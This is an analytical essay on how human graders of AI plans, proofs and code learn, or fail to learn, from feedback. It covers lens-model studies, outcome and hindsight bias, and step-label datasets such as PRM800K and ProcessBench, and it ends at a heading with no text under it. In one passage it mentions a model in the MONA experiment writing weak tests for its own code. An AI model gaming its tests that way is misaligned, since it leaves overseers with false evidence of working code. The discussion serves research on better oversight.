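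Most of these studies took place in laboratories, often with a few unrelated cues, and their results are averages over participants. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also faults earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error and other weaknesses in the studies' design. The exact averages therefore matter less than the finding that inconsistency reduces judges' accuracy about as much as weighting the cues badly does.

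### Replacing a judge with a formula of her own judgments

A developer can fix inconsistency without knowing any outcomes. The product G × Re is the accuracy a judge would have if she always applied her own weights the same way. In the meta-analysis, it averaged 0.64, while the judges' actual accuracy averaged 0.55.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, had already tested this idea on professionals. He reanalysed data that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician had used personality test profiles, made up of 11 scores, to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as clearly one or the other. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to the clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the formula's ratings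 with the diagnoses.

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on. Goldberg had fitted the formulas to the same cases, which might have given them an unfair advantage, so he also built formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other nine tenths. These were still more accurate than the clinicians 72% of the time.

Goldberg's averages show where the gain came from. Matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46, consistency 0.77 and C 0.08, and the equation gives

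0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

which is close to the 0.28 that the clinicians actually averaged. The formulas lost the 0.05, because a weighted sum can't reproduce whatever the clinicians saw beyond it. But perfect consistency raised the first part from 0.24 to 0.31, which more than made up for the loss. Goldberg blames inconsistency on boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Kahneman and Klein think that noise in human judgment is the only plausible explanation of his result.

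The improvement was small, from 0.28 to 0.31 on average. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians did better, at 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did no better than the average. A developer who can afford several graders per step may therefore gain more from averaging their ratings than from modelling one grader. A formula that used the diagnoses reached 0.44, so the clinicians were missing much of the information in the test. This kind of replacement also helps less with experts. In the meta-analysis, formulas beat novices by 0.11 on average and experts by 0.01.

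A reward model resembles Goldberg's formulas, though it is far more complex, and it may also gain from removing the noise in graders' judgments. But a model that only imitates graders can't correct the weight they give each cue.

### Learning the right weights

To correct the weights, somebody has to find out how the cues relate to outcomes. Psychologists have studied this in a standard kind of experiment. On each trial, a participant sees the values of a few cues, predicts a number and then sees the true number. Karelaia and Hogarth had results from before and after such practice for 163 tasks, with an average of 103 trials. Accuracy started at 0.41 and rose by 0.18.

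Seeing the outcomes doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. People who received only outcomes improved by 0.15, while people who received no feedback improved by 0.26. The second figure comes from only 10 tasks, and the people in them started from a lower level, so outcomes probably don't do harm. But when Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the starting level and for features of the task, they found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. Earlier researchers had found that it helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Berndt Brehmer, who ran many of these experiments, wrote about the subject in *In one word: Not from experience* (1980).

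Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks in the learning studies were quite predictable, with an average Re of 0.82. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, which tells people about the cues and how they use them. When the content of the task gave no hint of how the cues worked, people did better with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback, even if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. A judge who sees only the outcome learns that she was wrong, but must still work out which of several cues misled her. Warning people about uncertainty isn't enough either. In *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) gave people various instructions about a task with a single cue, and found that telling them the task was probabilistic didn't get them to adopt a better strategy.

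Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome works better. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three parts, as Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues explain in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. For a grader of research plans they might look like this:

- **Task information** is about the world: "Plans with a pilot study succeeded more often, and the length of the plan made no difference."
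- **Cognitive information** is about the grader: "You give long plans higher scores."
- **Functional validity information** is about the fit between the two: "Your scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the results."

The review found that people learn more from task information than from information about their own habits. Later experiments by the same group also suggested this. In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues describe task information as the necessary part of cognitive feedback. In the meta-analysis, task information was the only kind of feedback with a reliable benefit. The benefit appeared in G × Rs, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge, but not clearly in accuracy itself.

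These experiments don't rule out learning from outcomes. In *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display, which depended on four to six cues. They used outcomes to discover the cues that the experimenters hadn't pointed out. The laboratory sessions were also far shorter than the years of practice it takes to become a skilled nurse or a chess master. The laboratory results mainly apply to people who get about a hundred outcomes and no explanation, and many graders probably get even less feedback.

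### How many outcomes does one cue take?

Task information has to come from somewhere, and in the end it comes from recorded outcomes. The number required depends on how strong the cue is. Suppose that a careful grader keeps a record of one cue, such as whether a plan includes a pilot study, and of how each plan turned out. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the relation if it exists, and no more than a 5% chance of finding one if it doesn't. A standard approximation for the number of outcomes she needs is

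*n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))*

and r is the true correlation between the cue and the outcome. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. If ten of the plans she has graded resolve each year, the waiting times are as follows.

| Correlation between cue and outcome | Outcomes needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 8½ |
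| 0.2 | 194 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 78 |

A correlation of 0.2 fits the invented research plans, because four unrelated cues that each correlate 0.2 with the outcome give an Re of √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. The grader of those plans would need 19 years to establish just one of her four cues.

A judge doesn't need statistical certainty before she uses a cue, and could go with what her experience suggests so far. But if the cue's true correlation with the outcome is 0.2, it will appear to point in the wrong direction about 30% of the time after ten outcomes, and about 11% of the time after forty. If the correlation is 0.5, this happens only about 7% of the time after ten outcomes, so judges can learn strong cues from experience fairly fast.

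The table's assumptions also favor the grader. One is that she chose the cue in advance and wrote everything down. If she instead looks back over twenty useless cues, she should expect one to pass the 5% test by luck. Another is that the relation stays the same for 19 years, but an AI developer may replace the model that writes the plans several times in a year.

Pooling outcomes across graders would shorten the wait. Twenty graders who each see ten different plans resolve in a year would together have about 200 outcomes. Somebody would have to collect and analyse the records and tell the graders which cues had worked, which is the kind of feedback that did best in the laboratory. The plans would also have to be similar enough for a cue to mean the same thing in all of them.

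### Agreement and accuracy

Developers who can't wait for outcomes often check whether their graders give the same grades, but graders can agree without being right. The lens equation can also compare two graders if the second grader's scores replace the outcomes. Suppose both graders of research plans give the cues the same weights, each has a consistency of 0.95, and C is zero. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. If matching (G) is 0.7 and predictability is 0.4, each grader's accuracy will be 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.27. If they had both learned entirely the wrong weights, G and their accuracy would be zero, but they would agree just as well.

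Agreement itself is easy to overstate, because graders who use one grade nearly all the time will agree often by luck. The usual correction is

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

where chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each gave out grades at random in the usual proportions.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two figures can differ. The researchers had the language model GPT-5.4 reason about freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, read each answer alongside the Court's own assessment. They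 marked whether each of the four steps was present, then rated its thoroughness from 1 to 5.

The graders disagreed about whether a step was present on only 11 of 240 steps, and the average pair of graders agreed 96.9% of the time. But κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.14 because graders rarely marked a step "missing". The published averages imply that they did so in just 13 of 720 marks. Graders who marked steps "missing" at random at that rate would agree 96.5% of the time, so the real graders gained only about 0.5 of the 3.5 points available above chance. If half of the steps had been missing, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 96.9% agreement would have given a κ of 0.94.

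The 97% agreement, which Raina and colleagues regard as strong, consists almost entirely of agreement that present steps were present, so it is almost no evidence that these graders can spot a missing one. The 13 "missing" marks were spread over the 11 disputed steps, and the three graders never all agreed that a step was missing. On nine of those steps, only one grader marked the step missing. Raina and colleagues call the low κ a known artifact of ratings that cluster at the top of the scale, and they are right that it doesn't show that the graders were careless.

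The study also had three AI models grade the same answers. On thoroughness, the models agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's α of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not validity". The principle is right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The students agreed so little that the average of three students is very noisy, and even a perfect measure of what they had in common would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

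The Court had decided every case in this study, so the grades could also be compared with outcomes. The students' ratings of thoroughness had a correlation of 0.08 with whether the model predicted the decision correctly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning is essentially unrelated to whether the prediction is right. But they had 60 graded answers from only 22 cases, and it takes 194 independent outcomes to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably. Even if all 60 were independent, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33. Also, 77% of the cases ended in a finding of violation, and the model did about as well as someone who always predicts one, so its correct predictions are weak evidence of how well it reasoned.

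## When does feedback teach the wrong lesson?

More graded cases would have helped settle whether good legal reasoning goes with correct predictions, but more cases don't always help. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas told a story about a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for recognising typhoid fever in its earliest stages. The doctor believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. His predictions were always right, but, as Kahneman and Klein point out in their retelling, he was infecting the patients himself because he didn't wash his hands between them.

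Thomas published this anecdote decades later, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen. But the doctor had what a learner seems to need, many predictions and clear feedback on each one, and every new case still strengthened a false belief that killed people.

### Where a judge learns and where she judges

Robin Hogarth used this doctor in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes to the judgments they test. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the learning setting, where a person gathers experience, with the target setting, where they apply it. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random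 error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

Their running example is a manager who hires people by test score and watches how they perform. The table lists their four kinds of systematic mismatch, each with a parallel for someone who grades an AI's plans.

| Mismatch | Hiring manager | Grader of AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting | He never sees how applicants with low scores would have done, because he didn't hire them | She never sees how the plans she rejected would have done |
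| The target setting covers only part of what he learned on | The best graduates have stopped applying and he hasn't noticed | A new AI model has stopped writing one kind of plan |
| Something in the learning setting changed the results | The people he hired got excellent mentors | The plans she approved got more money and staff |
| The cue has nothing to do with the result | He goes by physical appearance | She goes by how confident the plan sounds |

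A kind environment can still be very noisy, and a judge in one may predict worse than a judge in a mildly wicked one. But random errors tend to cancel over many cases, so a poker player who keeps playing learns to judge her bets more accurately. More cases don't remove a systematic mismatch, so a grader who has seen 300 distorted results will be more confident than one who has seen 30, but no more accurate.

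People usually assume the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues think they do so partly because the assumption is simple and partly because it often does no harm, since many decisions need only a rough direction. Even someone who knows cases are missing may not know how to correct for them, and Hogarth and colleagues say there is no clear answer in statistical theory either.

### The plans that nobody follows up

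Suppose a grader receives 100 plans, of which 60 would succeed if carried out. He has no skill and approves 30 at random. On average 18 of those succeed, so he sees a success rate of 60% and may think he judges plans fairly well. But he also rejected 42 good plans, and he will never find out that they would have succeeded. In total he made 46 correct decisions (18 good plans approved and 28 bad ones rejected), whereas he would have made 60 by approving everything.

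His success rate depends mostly on what share of the available plans would succeed. If 90 of the 100 would, choosing 30 at random would give him 27 successes on average, and he would look highly skilled.

Now suppose the plans he approves get money, staff and attention that raise their chance of success from 60% to 80%, so 24 of the 30 succeed. If the rejected plans went ahead without this help, someone checking them would find that 42 of 70 succeeded, or 60%. The correlation between his approvals and success is 0.19, almost the same as the accuracy of the invented grader of research plans in the last section, who did have some skill.

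Suppose another grader can pick good plans, and her approval brings no resources. Of the 30 plans she approved, 24 succeeded, the same as for the first grader, who has no skill. Of the 70 she rejected, 36 (51%) would have succeeded. A follow-up of rejected plans makes both graders look skilled. To tell them apart, someone has to pick a few rejected plans at random and give them everything an approved plan gets. About 80% of these would succeed for the first grader, the same rate as for the plans he approved, and about 51% for her. Ten such plans a year would not settle the question quickly, because six or fewer of the first grader's would succeed in about one year in eight, which could make him look skilled.

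Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 formal model of this problem. The model combines the validity of a person's judgment with the share of cases that would succeed anyway, the share that the person accepts, and the effect of acceptance on the result. Over a wide range of these conditions, people with poor judgment can learn to be overconfident and stay that way. Einhorn calls such situations "outcome-irrelevant learning structures", because good results follow whether or not the judgment was good.

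Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He serves those customers better, they tip better, and his belief grows. To test it, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgment is sound, the test will cost him money. They doubt that a waiter who understood all this would necessarily run the experiment. A developer whose graders seem to be doing well faces the same choice, because testing them means paying to try some plans that they think are bad.

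### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Even if no cases are missing and approval doesn't affect the outcome, people who review past decisions to learn from them find it hard to separate how good a decision was from how it turned out.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students' average rating of this decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven decisions that the students rated with both a good and a bad outcome, the difference averaged 0.70. It would probably have been larger if each student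 had seen only one version of each decision, since many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

The students may have taken the death as evidence that the physician had missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision maker knew things that the reviewer doesn't, so they designed another experiment to rule out that explanation. A man chooses between a certain $200 and a gamble on a fair roulette wheel with an 80% chance of winning $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, and nobody could know more about it than the participants did. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

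Most of the students asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings shifted anyway. Four of them said they had ignored the outcome, and all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

The first experiment was very small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated its heart operation scenario with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 when they read that the operation had succeeded and 0.68 when they read that it had failed. The gap was large for a psychology experiment, at 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. The study used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

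Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of the replication's online participants thought that the outcome *should* count, and rated its importance above 4 on a scale of 5. They said so after rating the decision, so they may have been justifying their ratings. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they showed the effect too (0.64 standard deviations), though with so few people the true size could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants may therefore have held a mistaken principle, the kind of mistake that instructions to graders could correct, but the 44 and Baron and Hershey's students showed the effect despite knowing the right principle.

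### Misremembering what was foreseeable

Knowing an outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) had students in Israel read 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read no ending, and others read one of four possible endings, presented as true. Everyone then estimated, from the facts in the passage, how probable each ending had been.

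Readers who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while readers told that the British had won gave it 57%. Readers falsely told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the ending. In all 24 comparisons, readers who were told an ending rated it as more likely than uninformed readers did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

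The outcome readers were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence of the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, people told that the British had won gave it an average of 5.8, while people told that the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. Anyone who grades reasoning step by step makes the same kind of judgment.

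Some of this change could be legitimate. Fischhoff acknowledges that a historian who had seen many similar wars could learn from one more result. But his second experiment weakens that defence. He told people the ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen. If people can't tell what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, they can't tell how much it has taught them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, describes this as a form of overconfidence, since people underestimate how much they have left to learn.

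Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), both added measures of depressive symptoms and have similar titles, so they may be related. Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people read how a scientific study was designed. Those who had seen the result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to replicate, than people who considered the same result as a possibility. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that replication as a success, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. The bias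 is probably real, but the failures are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

### What happens to a process grade when the grader knows the result

Suppose a developer wants process supervision but lets graders see how each plan turned out. Two plans contain the same reasoning, but one succeeds and the other fails through bad luck, and the graders give them 1.8 and 0.7, as in the heart operation. A reward model trained on thousands of such grades will average out much of the luck, but its scores will still depend on how often each type of plan succeeds. It will learn a score of about 1.6 for plans that succeed 80% of the time and about 1.2 for equally well-reasoned plans that succeed half the time. The grades therefore reflect both the quality of the reasoning and the outcome.

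This mixture might do little harm in a field where the measured outcome is what people want. But developers choose process supervision largely because measured outcomes can be corrupted, as when the model in the MONA programming experiment wrote weak tests for its own code. A grader who saw "all tests passed" before reading the reasoning would tend to overrate it, and her grades would then reward the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

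A grader who doesn't know a plan's odds of success can learn something from its outcome, so hiding the outcome removes useful evidence. If she thinks the plan had either an 80% or a 40% chance of success, and that both are equally likely, her estimate is 60%. If the plan then succeeds, she should raise the probability of the higher figure to two thirds and her estimate to 67%. In the roulette example, a win should not change her estimate because the odds are known. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study by Sezer and others in which the bias shrank when people considered the decision maker's intentions before giving their verdict, so graders who must know the result might do better if they go through the reasons first.

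### Holding graders to account

A developer must also decide whether to hold its graders accountable for outcomes, by checking how the work they approved turned out, or for process, by checking how they reached their grades.

Baron and Hershey's argument about evidence implies that outcomes are most informative to a reviewer when she can't see what the grader knew, especially if the grader has a motive to misdescribe it. If she has the same plan, sources and odds as the grader had, the outcome adds nothing to her assessment of that one decision.

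Outcome accountability also gives graders an incentive to distort their own feedback. A grader judged by the success rate of approved plans does best by approving only a few near-certain ones and rejecting every risky plan, even those worth trying. Nobody will then see which rejected plans would have succeeded, and the grader won't volunteer to approve some of them as a test. Employers may also react to noise. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that carried almost no information.

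Process accountability avoids these incentives, but the reviewer has to recognise good grading. If she learned from the same distorted experience as the grader, she will approve of his mistakes. She is also open to outcome bias if she reviews his reasoning after the plan has failed.

Outcome accountability seems best suited to graders who judge many similar pieces of work whose outcomes are known soon and aren't affected by the graders' approval. Weather forecasters come close to this. Process accountability makes more sense where there are few outcomes but a reviewer can check parts of the judgment, such as whether the grader read the cited study or did the arithmetic. Neither helps much when a grader judges the value of steps in a thirty-year policy, because the outcomes come too late and the reviewer's own sense of good reasoning is as untested as the grader's.

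### Precautions

The easiest precaution is to record the grade before anyone knows the outcome, along with the grader's estimated probability of success and the steps she thought mattered most. The strongest evidence for doing this is Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people who already knew the outcome misjudged what they would have thought without knowing it. A grade recorded in advance also satisfies MONA's rule that approval must not depend on what happens after the action, provided that nobody revises it later. Someone other than the grader can then compare the records with the results, and the grader still learns from the comparison.

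The developer can also keep approval from changing the result. If the people who carry out a plan don't know what grade it got, and every plan gets the same budget, the grade can't affect whether the plan succeeds. This will often be impractical in a company, since the point of approving a plan is usually to put resources into it.

Following up rejected work takes more effort, but AI makes some of it much easier than it was for the hiring manager, who could not employ the people he had turned down just to see how they did. A developer can let an AI carry out a rejected plan for a computer program in an isolated test environment and look at the result. A large enough random sample of the rejected plans is sufficient. It has to be random because a grader who chooses which plans to reconsider will probably choose those he was least sure about. The developer would use the results to correct the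 graders but not to reward the AI, since that would be outcome supervision again.

When real feedback can't be fixed, it may be possible to practise on artificial feedback. Hogarth and Soyer let people experience the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another, on problems that people typically get wrong. Their judgments were quite accurate, and they were confident in those judgments. But someone has to know how a process works before they can simulate it. A programmer can simulate a roulette wheel or a portfolio of shares with given odds, and a grader could use this to learn how often a good bet loses. Nobody can yet write a program that simulates which research plans succeed.

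## Do graders of mathematics and code get the feedback they need?

Mathematics and programming are probably the best fields for a grader to learn in. If she doubts a line of algebra or code, she can put numbers into the algebra or run the code, so she doesn't have to wait years to find out whether she was right, as she might when grading a plan. How much graders actually learn depends on how hard the problems are and whether anybody tells them about their mistakes.

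### Finding people who can grade

Uesato and colleagues tested 91 people who had applied to grade solutions to school word problems. Each candidate graded four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Only 21 candidates passed, which required getting at least three right.

For a fifth of the training problems, more than one person graded the same solutions. Four graders agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, and the researchers discarded their work after finding that they were usually the ones in error. The other 17 agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a κ of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers measured agreement on the same problems they had used to screen out graders.

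Agreement was much weaker when every solution had the right final answer and graders judged only whether all the steps were sound. They agreed 87% of the time, but κ was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues think that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly obvious mistake, but that a mistake can be subtle when the answer is still right. Such mistakes were also rare, and κ falls when one grade is rare, as it did for the law students.

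Two people read each of about 200 solutions from the system with the fewest reasoning errors, and they never both objected to the same one. The share counted as faulty is therefore 6.8%, or about 14 solutions, if one objection is enough, and zero if both readers must object.

The study's main result depends on these grades. Among solutions with right answers, the best AI trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best one trained with step grades. The two ways of counting give overlapping ranges, 2.1% to 22.8% for the first system and 0.5% to 7.1% for the second. But noise in the grading should affect both systems, so the ranking is more believable than the exact rates.

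### Correcting graders as they work

Lightman and colleagues took more care with the graders who produced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels on harder mathematics. Graders labelled each step "positive", "neutral", or "negative" if it was wrong or unreasonable, and in most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they labelled 30 problems on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called wrong, and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If each problem counted once, a grader whose long-run agreement was only 65% would still pass about one time in eight.

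The checks therefore had to continue after the test. Most of the grading took place in ten rounds, and in each one the researchers slipped in 10 to 20 more problems they had already labelled. They removed graders whose work had deteriorated too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes for the rest. This is close to what Kahneman and Klein ask for, since the graders practised on many steps and learned about typical errors while they were still working. It also resembles task information, the kind of feedback that worked best in the laboratory. The weakness of this method is that the labels used to check the graders were the researchers' own opinions.

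The graders saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular route. In the main part of the project, only about 13% of the solutions ended in the right answer, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. In a simulation, this selection made the labels 2.6 times as efficient for training. But it also meant that graders usually knew a solution contained a mistake, which makes the mistake easier to find and may tempt them to blame a sound step. Someone who grades an AI's proof of a new theorem doesn't know in advance whether it contains a mistake, so skill gained on PRM800K may not carry over completely.

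Besides checking agreement, we can test these labels by how well a reward model trained on them finds correct solutions. The model picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answer. Its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems held back from training. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap between them. In a smaller experiment, both kinds of reward model learned from identical solutions, with the large reward model standing in for human graders, and they ranked in the same order. If the graders had responded mainly to style, their labels would hardly have helped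 a model find right answers.

### Do developers still use step grades?

Outsiders can't tell how much the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 learn from step grades because companies keep the training of closed models secret, as Pandit, Xu and colleagues point out in *Hard2Verify* (2025). Open models have improved mainly by training on problems whose answers a program can check. *Hard2Verify* cites research in which step rewards from a learned model gave only limited gains over final-answer rewards. It attributes this to how researchers define step rewards, which measure whether a step could still lead to a correct short answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

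In mathematics, automatic labelling and formal checkers can grade individual steps without people. When an AI takes actions instead, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). This applies to much of the work of a programming assistant that opens files, edits them and runs commands.

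Each human label still seems to be more useful than an automatic one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, trained a reward model on the human labels in PRM800K, and it located errors in hard problems better than several published models, some of which had learned from automatic labels. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) attributes one model's strong result with only 264,000 training examples to the quality of its human labels, though a model trained on 1.8 million examples did better.

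People who audit automatic labels disagree with a fair number of them. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies an AI that reasons step by step to write tests that should reveal bugs in programs. The researchers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, about 10%. That figure may be too low, because they corrected existing labels instead of writing their own, which can bias people toward the labels they see. In *PRO-Step*, which covers search tasks, the researchers agreed with their AI labeller on 84% of steps.

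### Agreement on harder problems

ProcessBench provides the clearest evidence on how problem difficulty affects grading. Zheng and colleagues recruited graders with doctoral-level mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Each grader looked for the first error in an AI's solution. Graders were not supposed to solve the problems themselves, but on competition problems they hesitated when unsure of the right approach, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then gave them reference solutions.

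Three people graded each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three of the five gave the same verdict. The agreement figures below combine those published for solutions with and without errors.

| Problem set | Level | First three graders agreed | Right answer, but an error in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 81% | 3.5% |
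| MATH | competition | 73% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 64% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 56% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls steadily as problems get harder, and the real decline is probably steeper, because the figures leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded. Some decline is expected, because solutions to harder problems have more steps and so give graders more ways to disagree about where an error is. But this can't explain why unanimity also fell on solutions without errors, from 96% on GSM8K to 80% on Omni-MATH.

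The same difficulty arises when experts grade whole proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts judged AI proofs in graph theory, and their agreement (κ) was only 0.52 to 0.57.

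Experts can settle many of these differences by talking. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded 108 solutions separately, then discussed their disagreements and refined their protocol. In the main project, two experts graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any pair of grades more than a point apart. Discussion gives better feedback here than in most fields, because once one expert points out a gap in a proof, both can usually see it. However, each expert could read an AI's judgment of the proof before grading, so some of their agreement may come from the AI.

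Careful grading of hard proofs is slow. Pandit and colleagues had graders, most with advanced mathematics degrees, mark 1,860 steps of Olympiad-level solutions by leading AI systems of 2025. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, with official solutions available and three rounds of review. At that rate, a set as large as PRM800K would take one person more than a century of full-time work.

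Automatic graders can't yet fill the gap reliably. One reward model scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these proofs, and the weaker models in the comparison marked nearly every step as correct. The strongest, GPT-5, did far better. *LemmaBench* (2026) had expert mathematicians review proofs of research-level lemmas after an AI judge had accepted them. The experts agreed with the judge in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on which model wrote the proof, but they reviewed only 44 proofs in all, so these percentages are rough.

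Long reasoning makes even simple steps hard to check, because a step may contradict something a grader read many steps earlier. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI's attempt at a logic puzzle in which step 66 opened two cases and step 90 contradicted the assumption of the first. A reward model missed the contradiction and flagged step 112, where the AI correctly gave up on that case. Across three kinds of puzzle, the reward model had flagged 9% of the unsupported steps that human annotators confirmed, while a method that tracked everything established so far had flagged 80%. The reward model specialized in mathematics, so it may have been at a disadvantage on puzzles.

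Li and colleagues' annotators had more trouble deciding whether the AI had given up too early on an approach that could still have worked. They could rarely tell from the text of the solution, so the researchers also showed them a record of what the AI had established while trying that approach. Even in a puzzle with fixed rules, people needed help to judge the value of an approach.

### What a right answer is worth

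The last column of the ProcessBench table shows that a correct final answer is a less reliable sign of sound reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, only 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with about half on Omni-MATH. A grader who learned on easy problems to trust solutions with correct answers would therefore miss many errors on hard ones. The AI models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but a correct answer is probably still weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is harder.

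Answer keys can be wrong or ambiguous. One GSM8K problem asks how many fish two people caught at the beach, and lists starfish, sea horses and clownfish. The key gives 32, which counts the starfish. Starfish aren't fish, so a solver who left them out would answer 17, and a program that compares answers would mark her wrong. Uesato and colleagues removed problems that their graders flagged as ambiguous. On the fish problem, a grader marked a solution wrong for an unrelated reason, a blank line that the researchers would have ignored.

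In ProcessBench, fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly in the Olympiad-level sets, had a wrong final answer according to the answer key but no error that the graders could find. Either the key was wrong or the graders had all missed a mistake. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions, which is sensible for a test set, but they are also the cases people could learn the most from, because investigating each one could have revealed a mistake in either the key or the grading.

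### Formats that people like

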